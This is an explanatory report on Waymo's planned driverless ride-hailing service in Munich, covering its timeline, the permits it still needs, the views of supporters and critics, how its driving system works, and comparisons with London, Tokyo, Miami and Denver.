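# Waymo's planned robotaxi service in Munich

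## What Waymo announced for Munich

Waymo is an American company that develops self-driving cars and sells rides in them. It began as Google's self-driving car project and is now a separate company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. On 25 August 2026, Waymo announced that it was preparing a driverless ride-hailing service in Munich, the capital of Bavaria, and aimed to open it to the public towards the end of 2027. As of early December 2026, nobody can book a Waymo ride there. The company has cars in the city with people at the wheel, and it still needs German permits to run the cars with nobody at the wheel.

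Munich would be Waymo's first city in the European Union, but not the first EU city with robotaxis. Uber had launched autonomous rides in Zagreb, Croatia, with Verne and Pony.ai the week before, Mehraj (2026) reported for Reuters in *Waymo to begin testing autonomous vehicles in Munich*. Some coverage still described Waymo's service as the EU's first, including the headline of Kirstaedter (2026), *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich*.

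### The company and its size

Waymo announced its Munich plans in a blog post, *Servus München* (2026). The company said it had completed over 20 million trips, was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, and had covered more than 350 million kilometres with no human driving. The public could then ride in eleven parts of the United States, which the German news agency DPA listed in a report published as Bayerische Staatszeitung's *Robotaxis in München* (2026): Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and the San Francisco Bay Area.

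A week later, at the start of September, Waymo opened its service to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). This raised its total from 11 metropolitan areas to 14. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted only 13 after the same launch, but Waymo's own list that month had 14. Since then the company has mostly grown inside cities it already serves. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported on 27 October that Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area would gain that area within a week, a total of almost 650 square kilometres, or about twice the size of Munich.

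The most reliable ride figure covers only California, where Waymo reports to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was Waymo's busiest month in the state. On its web page for Munich, Waymo claims over 500,000 rides a week across all its cities. This figure is undated and comes from the company itself, but it fits the Californian data, since California would account for about seven in ten rides if the total were close to 500,000. The 4 million rides a month in Herger's title, which ends in a question mark, would mean more than 900,000 a week.

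The number of cars providing these rides is less certain because Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet sizes. Herger relied on estimates by Bloomberg. Mehraj noted that Waymo raised $16 billion from investors earlier in 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, so money does not seem to be the constraint.

Waymo had not yet launched its London service, although Kirstaedter listed London and Tokyo alongside the United States as places where it already operated robotaxis. Business Travel News Europe (2026) reported that Waymo planned to launch in London by the end of 2026, and that British media expected a possible delay into 2027.

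### Robotaxis, Level 4 and safety drivers

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. Level 4 automation, on a scale from 0 to 5, makes this possible. At Level 4, the car drives itself without needing a human to take over, but only within set limits, such as a particular part of a city or particular weather. According to DPA's *Uber to launch robotaxis in Munich with Israeli AI company* (June 2026), the car requires no attention from a driver. By contrast, the assistance systems in many private cars steer and brake but leave a person responsible for watching the road.

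Waymo calls its driving system the Waymo Driver. It consists of cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), a computer, and software that works out where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next and what the car should do.

A safety driver is a trained person who sits behind the wheel during tests and can take over. Waymo called them "autonomous specialists" in the August post and calls them "validation drivers" on its Munich page, where it notes that people often call them safety drivers. In this report, a car with a safety driver on board is not yet a robotaxi, although photo captions from Munich often call it one.

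Waymo describes a ride in American cities such as Phoenix roughly as follows. The passenger enters a destination in the Waymo app, which chooses the pickup and drop-off points and sends a message when the car is ready. The passenger unlocks the door with the app, gets in, fastens the seat belt and taps a button to start the ride. The car holds up to four passengers. Nobody sits in the driver's seat, and a screen shows passengers the route. A feature called Safe Exit is meant to make passengers watch for approaching cyclists as they get out. Ben (2026), in *Kommen die Robotaxis bald auch nach Deutschland?*, told German readers that using the service would feel much like ordering a car through Uber or Free Now, but without a driver.

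### The wording of the announcement

According to the post, people will first drive Waymo's cars manually across the city "in the coming weeks" to make a high-definition map, a detailed three-dimensional record of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. Tests with safety drivers will follow. Waymo's Munich page explains that the system drives during these tests while the safety driver sits ready, and that the company moves to cars with nobody at the wheel only after this stage. Waymo gives no date in either text for the start of the safety-driver tests or for the first trip with an empty driver's seat.

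The last step is opening the service to the public. Waymo wrote "we aim to open" it "towards the end of 2027", and the German version of the post is no firmer, using *wollen* ("we want to"). On its Munich page, Waymo says it is "working hard" to bring the service to Germany in 2027 and is still seeking the permits. Late 2027 is therefore a target, about sixteen months from the announcement, and meeting it depends partly on authorities that Waymo does not control. Headlines tended to make the date sound more certain. The Bayerische Staatszeitung, for example, reported in its headline that Waymo had announced a start for 2027, though the DPA text below it described only a plan.

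The start of the schedule was also misreported. Gerke (2026) wrote in the headline of *Waymo kommt nach Deutschland* that robotaxis were starting test drives in Munich. On the day of the post, Waymo had not announced that any such drives were under way; it had promised human-driven cars on the streets within weeks. The Next Web, in *Waymo is coming to Munich, with commercial service targeted for late 2027* (2026), gave the correct order of mapping, then tests with specialists at the wheel, then possibly a service. The word "testing" is easy to misread because it can cover anything from a person driving a car fitted with sensors to software driving under a person's supervision.

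In the rest of the post, Waymo cites crash figures that compare it favourably with human drivers, includes welcoming statements from German officials and the head of a guide dog school, and promises to invest in local fleet operations and create skilled jobs, without saying how many.

### The timeline so far

The paperwork for Waymo's German subsidiary began about four months before the company said anything publicly. The first entries below come from *Waymo's German Expansion Started Months Before Anyone Noticed* (2026), which traces how the subsidiary was set up and was published by the trade newsletter Road to Autonomy.

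- 28 April 2026: Waymo's chief financial officer, Steve Fieler, signs a power of attorney in California that allows agents in Frankfurt to set up a German company.
- 13 May: the agents found Waymo Germany GmbH, a limited company, before a Frankfurt notary.
- 15 June: the new company enters the commercial register in Munich.
- 25 June: Ben reports the subsidiary on the German technology site ifun.de, with the caution that founding a company is only a preparatory step.
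- 25 August: Waymo publishes its post on Munich. The same day Holt (2026), in *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*, reports that Waymo has set up subsidiaries in several European countries over the summer.
- 16 September: news of a partnership with the insurer Allianz appears, in Browning (2026), in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, among others. That evening the broadcaster ntv reports that Berlin may follow Munich.
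- 25 September: Herger, in *First Waymo Spotted in Munich* (2026), publishes a photograph of a Waymo car with a safety driver in one of the city's road tunnels.
- 27 September: a passer-by photographs a second car, on what Herger, in *Next Waymo Spotted in Munich* (2026), describes as a mapping run.
- 29 September: Herger, in *Waymo Depot Identified in Aschheim Near Munich* (2026), publishes a Reddit user's photograph of eight Waymo cars, with Munich number plates, in a car park just outside the city.
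- 30 September: a reader sees three different cars in one day, on the Mittlerer Ring, Leopoldstrasse and Gabelsbergerstrasse, as Herger, in *Waymos Are All Over Munich* (2026), reports the next day.

The subsidiary's stated purpose allows Waymo Germany to offer rides in autonomous vehicles itself and to provide services to other companies that offer them. Road to Autonomy took this as a sign of a strategy built around partners and several cities. That may be right, but a company can easily adopt a purpose this broad, and doing so doesn't commit it to either activity.

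The September photographs are better evidence, though limited. Members of the public took them, and one enthusiast's blog published them. They show that Waymo kept to its "coming weeks" timeline, since the first appeared exactly a month after Waymo's post. But a photograph of a person behind the wheel cannot show whether the person or the software is steering, so it is unclear how far Waymo has progressed. In September, Waymo was most likely mapping the city with people driving the cars, since it had said it would begin that way.

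No significant news about Waymo's Munich cars seems to have come out since 1 October. Waymo has promised to announce when fully autonomous operations begin in the city, but does not appear to have done so by early December. On its Munich page, the company still describes itself as testing and preparing, and it is not offering rides.

Waymo named only Munich in its August post, so the report about Berlin calls for caution. ntv's *Waymo plant Robotaxi-Start in München und Berlin* (2026) presents both cities as planned in its title, but according to its summary, Waymo is working on a start in Munich and "wohl auch in Berlin" (probably also in Berlin). Road to Autonomy had speculated about Berlin in June. Berlin would be an obvious second city, but there is little more to go on for now.

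### What Waymo has not said

The August post does not give a fleet size, service area, fares or operating partner, and more than three months later Waymo does not appear to have supplied these details. Limited information is available on some of them.

Business Insider, citing Kirstaedter, reported that Waymo would start with a small number of upgraded electric Jaguar I-Pace cars. The Aschheim photograph shows eight cars, the most anyone has shown in one place. They are there to prepare the service, and their number gives little indication of how many cars would carry passengers in 2027. newmobility.news' *Waymo picks BMW’s backyard for first EU robotaxi service* (2026) pointed out that Waymo had not named the vehicle passengers would ride in, although the company's German page shows a Jaguar. In the United States, Waymo also runs the Ojai, a vehicle built specifically for driverless ride-hailing.

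Waymo lists 17 districts where it will test, from Altstadt-Lehel in the centre to Hadern and Ramersdorf-Perlach further out, and says the list is not complete. It says its test cars typically run around the clock, seven days a week. A company can test in a district for a year and still leave it out when the service opens, and Waymo has not said which of the 17 it would serve first.

Waymo has not said how much rides would cost, even relative to taxis, or which app people would use. Its riders in Austin and Atlanta book through Uber, but Uber has its own robotaxi project in Munich with the Israeli firm Autobrains, so Waymo seems more likely to use its own app.

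The best clue to an operating partner, the firm that would clean, charge and dispatch the cars, is a job advertisement. By late June, the German autonomous-services arm of Transdev, a public transport operator, was looking for an operations manager for autonomous driving in Munich who would oversee a fleet and its depots and report to a client. The newsletter Road to Autonomy noted that the advertisement resembled those of Waymo's partners in the United States, where Transdev already runs Waymo fleets in several markets. The client could be Waymo or another company, and the newsletter raised the connection only as a question.

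## Who supports the plan, who objects, and where they disagree

Most of the people who have spoken publicly about Waymo's Munich plan since August support it. Waymo's announcement included endorsements from a federal transport official, the head of the Bavarian State Chancellery and the head of a guide dog school. Outright opposition in the city is hard to find. A large Munich taxi operator wants robotaxis of its own, and one of the most pointed questions about traffic came from outside Bavaria, from a transport group in North Rhine-Westphalia.

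### The case for the plan

Waymo's main argument is safety. In its August post, Waymo claimed that over 350 million kilometres its cars had 16 times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, 14 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 6 times fewer that injured cyclists. If similar ratios held in Munich, each kilometre driven by the Waymo Driver instead of a person would carry a lower risk of injury, so delaying the service would lead to more injuries. The argument only applies to trips that a person would otherwise have driven, because passengers who switch from the underground to a car gain no safety.

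Waymo also argues that the service will improve access and create local jobs. Tekedra Mawakana, one of its two chief executives, promised the jobs and called the community's trust the "top priority". The company presents the service as an addition to public transport, cycling and walking.

Fred Roeder (2026), in the opinion piece *Waymo in Munich*, argued that driverless cars would make trips such as the taxi ride from Munich airport to the centre, which costs €80 to €90, more affordable. He had in mind passengers on late flights and people who live far from any bus or train. He also cited around 20,000 road deaths a year in Europe and said drivers were at fault in 67% of all accidents. His case is appealing for consumers, but it assumes more than Waymo has offered. Waymo has not promised cheap rides, and the airport is outside the city limits and therefore outside all 17 districts on the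 company's list of test areas.

The federal and Bavarian governments see the announcement mainly as good news about Germany. Christian Hirte, parliamentary state secretary (a junior minister) at the federal transport ministry, said that Germany had already put its legal framework in place and that Waymo had now recognised the country as a location "offering legal certainty". A company that must map a city, test for months and equip a depot before it earns its first fare needs to know that the rules allow a permanent service as well as an experiment.

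Hirte also took Waymo's interest as proof that the German market is attractive. That argument is weaker because Munich is not Waymo's only choice in the EU. In October, Waymo said it also planned to launch in Madrid in 2027, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *German Taxi Operator Deploying up to 500 Autonomous Taxis Under Deal* (2026).

Florian Herrmann, who heads the Bavarian State Chancellery, said that Bavaria's carmakers, suppliers, researchers and start-ups had made the state a good place for self-driving cars, and that it now had to move quickly from tests to real use. Bavaria's economy minister, Hubert Aiwanger, called the announcement a "milestone", as Kirstaedter reported. Herrmann and Hirte differ a little on the law. Hirte said Germany has already built the legal framework, while Herrmann promised to "cut red tape" and remove barriers that evidently remain. Both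 could be right if the law is sound but the permits under it are slow.

The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed the plan on the day it was announced. Its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, began his statement with *endlich* ("finally"). He expected Munich to become a European pioneer alongside Hamburg, where the Volkswagen subsidiary Moia had been testing rides with passengers since mid-July. He said the goal was for Germany to become a lead market, a country that adopts a technology early and shapes how others use it. He also spoke of Germany moving from trials to regular service, a step Waymo has not yet taken in Munich.

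### Blind passengers and wheelchair users

Maik Schubert, who runs the Schubert & Wetzel guide dog school, supports the plan. In Waymo's post, Schubert described the launch as a step towards safer travel for blind and visually impaired people, and said it would help with the barriers that guide dog users face in taxis and ride-hailing cars. Schubert did not list those barriers, but a familiar one is drivers refusing passengers with guide dogs, which cannot happen in a car with no driver. Passengers would also no longer depend on a stranger's patience, which is probably part of what Schubert meant by independence.

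But a driver can also help blind passengers by calling out from the kerb, leading them to the door and telling them exactly where the car has stopped. Waymo's app chooses the pickup point, and the passenger has to find a quiet electric car there, possibly across a cycle lane. Sound signals and spoken directions could provide much of the help a driver gives, but blind riders are the people to judge whether they do it well enough. The opinion of an association of blind people in Munich would carry more weight than that of a school whose statement Waymo chose to print.

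Wheelchair users have a stronger objection. Those who travel seated in their wheelchairs need a ramp or lift and someone to strap the chair down. Those who can move to a car seat may still need help folding the chair and lifting it into the boot. A taxi driver can do these jobs, but a driverless Jaguar I-Pace has no ramp and nobody to help, so a fleet of them could serve blind passengers well and be useless to many wheelchair users. In its post, Waymo refers to accessibility in general but not to wheelchairs. An operator could send a different vehicle with an attendant on request, but somebody would have to pay for both.

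Munich's taxi trade has the same financial problem. In a letter about a petition, published by the trade magazine Taxi Times (2025), it argued that the ordinary fare did not cover the longer approach drives and waiting times for wheelchair users, especially on short trips. It pointed to Würzburg, another Bavarian city, which gives no grants for converting vehicles but allows a €25 surcharge. The trade expected the supply of accessible taxis to grow with demand if it could count on that income. It said that even with the surcharge, a taxi would cost wheelchair users much less than a hire car or a specialist transport service.

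Munich did not take the advice quickly. In February 2026, Taxi Times was still running a headline about why the city had no wheelchair surcharge. A robotaxi service without wheelchair access would join a market where wheelchair rides are already hard to fund. It could make those rides scarcer if it took so much ordinary business from taxis that the accessible ones stopped operating.

### The taxi trade and the unions

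German taxi firms were in trouble before Waymo's announcement. Arnold (2026) wrote in *Taxifahren* on 6 August that the trade was in crisis and directed most of its anger at hire-car platforms such as Uber and Bolt. Arnold also reported on an academic discussion paper which found that the trade itself had failed to keep up with some trends.

Munich's biggest taxi operator seems determined to offer robotaxis of its own. On 27 October the Münchner Taxi-Zentrum (MTZ), which Reuters calls Germany's largest taxi operator, signed a letter of intent with the Californian company Tensor Auto for up to 500 self-driving taxis. According to Claims Journal, MTZ would run the cars in German cities under its own brand and subscribe to the driving technology. Passengers would book through the taxi channels they already use. The companies hope to place another 10,000 vehicles with taxi and fleet operators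 across Europe within 24 months of the car becoming available there.

Herger (2026) reports in *Munich Taxi Company Orders 500 Robotaxis* that the deal was signed by Gregor Beiner, who runs MTZ, is president of the national taxi and hire-car association, and chairs the European group Taxis 4 Smart Mobility. Herger traces the deal to December 2025, when a small group of German and Austrian taxi operators visited the San Francisco Bay Area to ride in self-driving cars and meet the companies that make them. Herger says the visitors were less interested in whether robotaxis work than in what it would take to bring them to Europe and who could supply them.

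The taxi trade's tone used to be very different. When companies were promising driverless cars for 2025, a target they missed, Taxi Times told its Munich readers that such dates were mainly meant to keep shareholders happy.

The case for Beiner's approach is that the taxi company keeps its customers. Under the Tensor model, the taxi operator runs the service and controls the fleet, the customer relationship and the data, while the technology company does not run the service. Because the operator takes the bookings, it can look for a new technology supplier, which makes it more secure than a firm that only cleans and charges another company's cars under a contract it could lose. On this view, driverless taxis are acceptable, perhaps even welcome, as long as a taxi company runs them. This view is inferred from the deal, as no Munich taxi firm appears to have commented publicly on Waymo's plan.

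The deal is also less firm than the order Herger reported. The companies call it a letter of intent, including in the title of Tensor Auto's *Tensor und das Münchner Taxi Zentrum unterzeichnen eine Absichtserklärung* (2026). They disclosed no financial terms, and the deal depends on Germany granting Level 4 approvals. MTZ, like Waymo, therefore has an interest in the authorities approving driverless cars.

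None of this, including Beiner's signature, shows what drivers think. A taxi owner can replace a driver with a subscription and stay in business, but the driver loses the job. A driver who owns a single cab has a business to protect but may not have the capital to convert it. The position of Verdi, the large German service-sector union, on Waymo's Munich plan is unclear, which does not imply consent.

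### Support with conditions

The Munich city government's clearest statement on the plan so far is an undated notice on its business pages, *The robotaxi provider Waymo is coming to Munich*. The notice presents the plan as a sign of the city's strength as a hub for carmakers, technology companies and research. It repeats Waymo's totals for trips and distance and sets no conditions. It also describes Munich as only the second European city, alongside London, that would have commercial robotaxis, which overlooks Zagreb. The notice is promotional and doesn't cover what the council or the transport planners would want from Waymo.

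Conditions on Waymo's service might come from council groups, some of which have already filed motions for minimum hire-car fares. Under German law, most cars booked through Uber are hire cars with drivers, which do not have to charge the fixed taxi fares. A city document, Landeshauptstadt München's *Vollzug des Personenbeförderungsgesetzes (PBefG)* (2026), lists two such motions. The Greens and the SPD, with their allies, filed one in June 2024, citing social standards and a working taxi trade. The Left and its partner, the satirical party Die PARTEI, filed the other in February 2026 and demanded immediate action.

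Neither motion was about robotaxis, and both date from the council term that ended in spring 2026. But they show that parties on the left of the council were willing to raise the price of app-booked rides to protect taxis. If the city applied such a minimum fare to driverless cars, it would limit the cheap rides that Roeder hopes for, and supporters of low fares and supporters of fair competition would disagree over how high the minimum should be.

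Munich's municipal utility, Stadtwerke München, and its transport operator, MVG, are testing three self-driving Volkswagen ID. Buzz vans with the engineering company IAV in a research project called MINGA. The tests are in Gern, a neighbourhood in the west of the city, at first without passengers and with safety drivers on board. The partners want the vans to run on demand and make public transport more flexible. Services like this usually pick up several passengers going the same way, while a Waymo car carries one party at a time.

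MVG's opinion of Waymo is also unclear, but its project shows what planners mean by tying driverless cars to buses and trains. The operator decides where the vans go, and can use them to fill gaps in the network or bring people to a station. A private robotaxi company has a commercial reason to send its cars where people already pay for rides, and those areas often have good train service too. Planners argue that a city should set its terms before the fleets grow, because it is harder to take permission away from a service once it is popular.

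The other worry is traffic. The day after Waymo's announcement, VCD Nordrhein-Westfalen (2026), the regional branch of an environmental transport club, wrote in a social media post that Germany already had enough cars. It said the important question was whether robotaxis would replace cars or put more vehicles on overloaded streets. The magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft asked whether robotaxis compete with public transport or are a sensible addition to trains, buses and self-driving on-demand vans. Waymo says its cars complement the existing networks, but its August post contains no commitment that would guarantee this, such as shared rides, joint tickets or a limit on the number of cars.

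### Welcome, but build it in Europe

In Waymo's post, Hirte praised the company's choice of Germany, then said that Europe should not just use such technologies but also "develop and operate them here". The Next Web pointed out the tension between that goal and welcoming an American company. A government might hold both positions, reasoning that a strong foreign competitor will give the authorities experience, get the public used to robotaxis and push domestic companies to move faster. The risk is that the foreign company will already have the passengers by the time the domestic ones are ready.

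Herger, who generally favours robotaxis, thinks the damage is already plain, and on 27 August called Waymo's arrival a "stinging blow" to German carmakers. It stings partly because Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's self-driving project from 2009, comes from Solingen in western Germany, and because his Stanford University team won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, in a Volkswagen.

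Munich-based BMW told the newspaper Abendzeitung that it wants to concentrate on private cars (*Robotaxis bald in München*, 2026), and it does not accept that it has missed anything. Ferdinand Dudenhöffer, a German car industry analyst, suspects that BMW has less flattering reasons for this choice.

Roeder sees no conflict. He says Waymo builds the driving system and leaves the cars to others, so BMW or Audi could supply them. That might not satisfy Hirte if the profit and know-how end up in the driving software, because Europe would then be left with the less valuable part of the business.

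For now, Munich offers little to people who want a European system. MTZ chose a Californian supplier, and Uber is working in the city with the Israeli firm Autobrains and the Chinese firm Momenta. MVG's three vans, however, come from a German manufacturer.

### Public opinion

Supporters quote a 2025 Bitkom survey in which 56% of Germans said they would use an autonomous taxi. Bitkom's press release gives neither the number of people asked nor the wording of the question. It also describes the result in two slightly different ways, as willingness to "get into" a self-driving taxi in the headline and to "use" one in Rohleder's statement. Trying a ride out of curiosity takes much less commitment than relying on the service to get to work.

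The survey also came before Waymo's announcement and covered all of Germany, so it does not show what people in Munich think of this plan. It is reasonable evidence that many Germans do not rule out the idea, but it does not distinguish how many of the other 44% would refuse from how many were unsure.

Better evidence may come soon, because some people in Munich can now judge self-driving cars from experience. *Robotaxis* (Dernbach, 2026) reported on 18 November that selected Uber customers could ride in them there for the first time. Momenta supplies the technology, and a safety driver stays on board.

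People willing to ride in a robotaxi may still object to having the cars outside their windows, and a survey about taking a ride would not pick up that objection. In London, residents complained in June that Waymo's cars were noisily shunting back and forth during mapping, according to media reports that Kirstaedter cites. Munich residents may react differently, but those in the test districts could have similar complaints, since Waymo says its test cars typically run around the clock.

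### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to six questions.

1. Can Waymo make its system ready for Munich by late 2027? Snow and ice are an obvious doubt, and Waymo's other chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, counts them among the hardest conditions for self-driving cars.
2. Will the German authorities grant the approvals in time? Hirte's confidence in the law and Herrmann's promise to clear away obstacles both depend on the answer.
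3. Are the cars safer than human drivers, and would results from American roads carry over to a city with Munich's trams, cyclists and weather?
4. What would happen to taxi and ride-hailing drivers, and would the new jobs in depots and control rooms be ones that they could get?
5. Would robotaxis replace private cars and support public transport, or would they add traffic and draw passengers away from trains and buses?
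6. What do German carmakers stand to lose or gain, and can any rival service keep Waymo from dominating the market?

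## How Waymo prepares a new city, and what Munich will demand

Waymo uses the same basic software in every city, so much of what it needs for Munich already exists. It still has to map the city, adapt the software to German traffic rules and find out where the system performs poorly on local streets. How long this takes depends on how the system works and how much Munich differs from the places where Waymo already drives.

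### How the Waymo Driver works

The Waymo Driver senses its surroundings with lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar measures the distance to each surface by timing the reflections of laser pulses, which gives the shape of the street in three dimensions. Cameras capture colour and text, which the software needs for traffic lights and signs. Radar measures how fast objects are moving and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust that would blind a camera. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), posted the day after the Munich announcement, argues that cameras alone are not enough for a large driverless service.

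Waymo says on its Munich page that its sensors have a range of up to 300 metres in any weather. Highways News' *Waymo announces 19 London Boroughs (and the City of London)* reports that the company claims up to 500 metres for its cars in London. Neither figure shows how well the software can tell a child from a bollard at that distance. "Any weather" is also optimistic, because snowflakes reflect laser light too.

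The software must also locate the car more precisely than satellite navigation can. A satellite position can be several metres off between tall buildings, enough to put the car in the wrong lane, and the signal disappears in road tunnels like the one where a passer-by photographed Waymo's first Munich car. The software therefore finds the car's position by matching the kerbs, walls and poles that the sensors detect to those on the high-definition map.

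Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how one part of the software then combines the data from all three sensors over time to identify objects and follow their movements. A slower part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. In the August post, Waymo adds the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand, and concedes that such models are too slow to control a car directly and poor at judging space.

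A third part uses both results to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car. For example, a cyclist approaching a parked delivery van will probably swing out to pass it, so the software should favour a path that slows the car and leaves room. A separate validation layer then checks the path against the laws of physics and the traffic rules, and can block it.

This validation layer is Waymo's main answer to competitors that train a single AI system to turn sensor data directly into steering. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, points out that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that there is no way to "hit refresh" in a car. That is a good reason for a second check, but the validation layer also uses AI, so it can make mistakes too.

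### Outdated maps and remote assistance

Roadworks make maps out of date, and Munich has had large building sites in its centre for years because of its second S-Bahn tunnel. Waymo uses the map as one input alongside the sensors, so its cars should respond to a barrier that lidar detects even if the map shows an open lane. The map covers what stays the same, so the onboard computer can devote more of its processing to changes such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

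Waymo says an AI-driven system continuously updates its maps, but does not explain how the software resolves conflicts between the map and the sensors, or how long a correction takes to reach the other cars. An outdated map is more likely to make a car hesitate than crash, but even a few dozen cars hesitating on the Mittlerer Ring would be a nuisance.

When the software cannot choose a path, for example because a lorry is blocking a one-way street, the car can send a request for remote assistance to a Waymo employee. The employee looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a way round, but does not steer or brake. The software still determines whether it can follow the suggestion safely. German law gives a related job to the technical supervisor, who must watch over driverless vehicles from a distance.

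Remote assistance works as long as few cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests that staff fell behind and cars stood still at junctions. A Munich service would need enough staff on duty to handle a similar surge in requests, including people who can read German roadworks signs.

### From mapping to public rides

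After manual mapping and tests with safety drivers, Waymo normally tests cars with nobody at the wheel and lets its staff ride in them before inviting the public, according to the April 2026 news report *London gets closer to its first robotaxi service as Waymo begins testing*.

Waymo usually opens a city to the public in two steps. San Diego and Tampa got their first riders on 1 September 2026, but Waymo opened booking to everyone with the app only on 14 October. Munich's opening "towards the end of 2027" could therefore be for a limited number of invited riders.

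The manual driving also provides material for simulation. In London, Waymo's specialists drove tens of thousands of miles by hand, and the company used this experience to train its software in a simulated version of the city (Waymo, 2026). The simulator can turn a recorded street scene into the same scene at night or in bad weather, with other traffic that reacts to the car. In principle, engineers could simulate a snowy Leopoldstrasse in May. Another program, the Critic, searches recorded drives for poor behaviour so that engineers can correct it and test the new version.

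But Waymo argues that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace experience with nobody at the wheel. In the August post, it says driverless operation reveals new situations that safety drivers or simulations might hide. If so, some of Munich's problems will appear only in the last stages, when Waymo has the least time to fix them.

### London

London is the closest comparison for Munich because it is also a large European city in a country where Waymo had never offered rides. Waymo (2025) announced in October 2025 that it intended to offer driverless rides there in 2026. Its cars were on London's roads by 8 December, according to a Waymo message reproduced in LBC's *Waymo's self-driving robotaxis arrive in London ahead of 2026 UK launch*. Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026) reported that in late January people were driving about 24 of them to map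 the city. In mid-April, after about four months of manual driving, Waymo began letting the software drive with specialists at the wheel.

The rest of the schedule slipped. According to UKROEd's *Further details provided on autonomous vehicle pilot in London*, Waymo said early in 2026 that a pilot service would start in April and that the public could ride from as soon as September. But in April it was only starting its supervised tests. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reported that, as of mid-September, no company had permission to sell driverless rides in London. Britain requires one agency to list the vehicle as safe for self-driving in London, another to issue a passenger permit, and Transport for London to consent. None of these three steps was complete in late August.

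It is harder to tell whether Waymo's software would have been ready. *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) blames the delay on infighting at Transport for London, a power struggle in City Hall and "tech hiccups". Dmitri Dolgov, one of Waymo's two chief executives, wrote in April that the core driving AI was "generalizing very well" to London. The permits alone are enough to explain the delay, so it does not show whether the software can adapt to a European city in a year.

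As of early December 2026, Waymo does not appear to have opened its London service, almost eight months after supervised tests began. At the start of November, Uber and the British company Wayve were offering self-driving rides in London, but with licensed drivers on board, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). Britain plans to introduce its full rules for self-driving vehicles in 2027.

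Londoners have also complained about noisy mapping cars, as Kirstaedter mentions. The complaints date from June, when the software had already been driving in London for two months, so either mapping continued alongside the tests or residents called any Waymo car that kept coming back a mapping car. The cars are electric, but electric cars in Europe have to make a warning sound at low speed, and a car that repeatedly reverses under a bedroom window at night can easily wake people. Waymo could keep test cars off quiet streets at night in Munich, though it would then collect less night-time data there.

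### Tokyo and two American cities

Waymo has been in Tokyo longer. It announced its plans there in December 2024 with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO, and Nihon Kotsu's drivers began driving Waymo's cars by hand in seven central wards in April 2025. At the end of March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that the software was driving with those drivers behind the wheel. In September it said this had been happening "over the past year". The manual stage therefore lasted between about five and eleven months.

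Waymo's cars in Tokyo still had drivers on board in September 2026, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*, and there seems to have been no driverless launch since. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* describes a plan to start with a small fleet and expand to around 100 cars, subject to the authorities' approval and the completion of Waymo's tests. If Waymo opens the service to passengers in 2027, it will do so 21 to 32 months after its first manual drives in the city.

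American launches have been much quicker. Waymo announced around the start of December 2024 that it would test in Miami, removed the safety drivers from its cars there in November 2025 and carried its first public riders in January 2026. Awan (2026) reported that the service was open to the public by April. In Denver, Waymo began driving in September 2025 and opened to riders on 1 September 2026.

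| City | Announcement | People driving | Software driving, with safety driver | Nobody at the wheel | First public rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | October 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 | No announcement | None yet |
| Tokyo | December 2024 | April 2025 | By March 2026 | No announcement | Target: 2027 |
| Miami | Around December 2024 | Early 2025 | During 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
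| Denver | September 2025 | September 2025 | Before September 2026 | Before September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Munich | August 2026 | September 2026 | No announcement | No announcement | Target: late 2027 |

There are about fifteen months between the first sightings of Waymo's cars in Munich and the end of 2027. The service would open in September 2027 if preparation took as long as in Denver, or in mid-2028 at the earliest if it took as long as in Tokyo. Waymo already knew American roads and rules when it arrived in Denver, whereas in Tokyo it had to learn to drive on the left in a country where it had never operated. Munich falls somewhere between the two, because traffic keeps to the right, as in the United States, and the German legal framework is already in place, but the signs, priority rules and street layouts are new to Waymo.

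### Snow and ice

The most serious technical doubt is whether the cars can drive safely in winter. Snow buries the kerbs and lane markings that the software compares with its map, though walls and lamp posts remain visible. Slush and ice can cover the sensors. Braking distances are several times longer on ice, so the software has to estimate how slippery the road is before the car starts to slide. Ploughed snow can also narrow a street by a metre on each side.

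Kirstaedter reported in August that Waymo still kept safety drivers on board in American cities with harsh winters because of snow and ice, which Dolgov counts among the hardest conditions. Waymo is more optimistic on its Munich page, where it says that it already operates in several American cities where it snows every year and has tested through entire harsh winters.

Both statements can be true, because "operates" can include driving with a person at the wheel. Waymo's map of cities includes four very snowy ones, Minneapolis, Detroit, Chicago and Boston, but the public cannot ride in any of them yet. Of the 15 American areas where the public can ride, only Denver has long, snowy winters.

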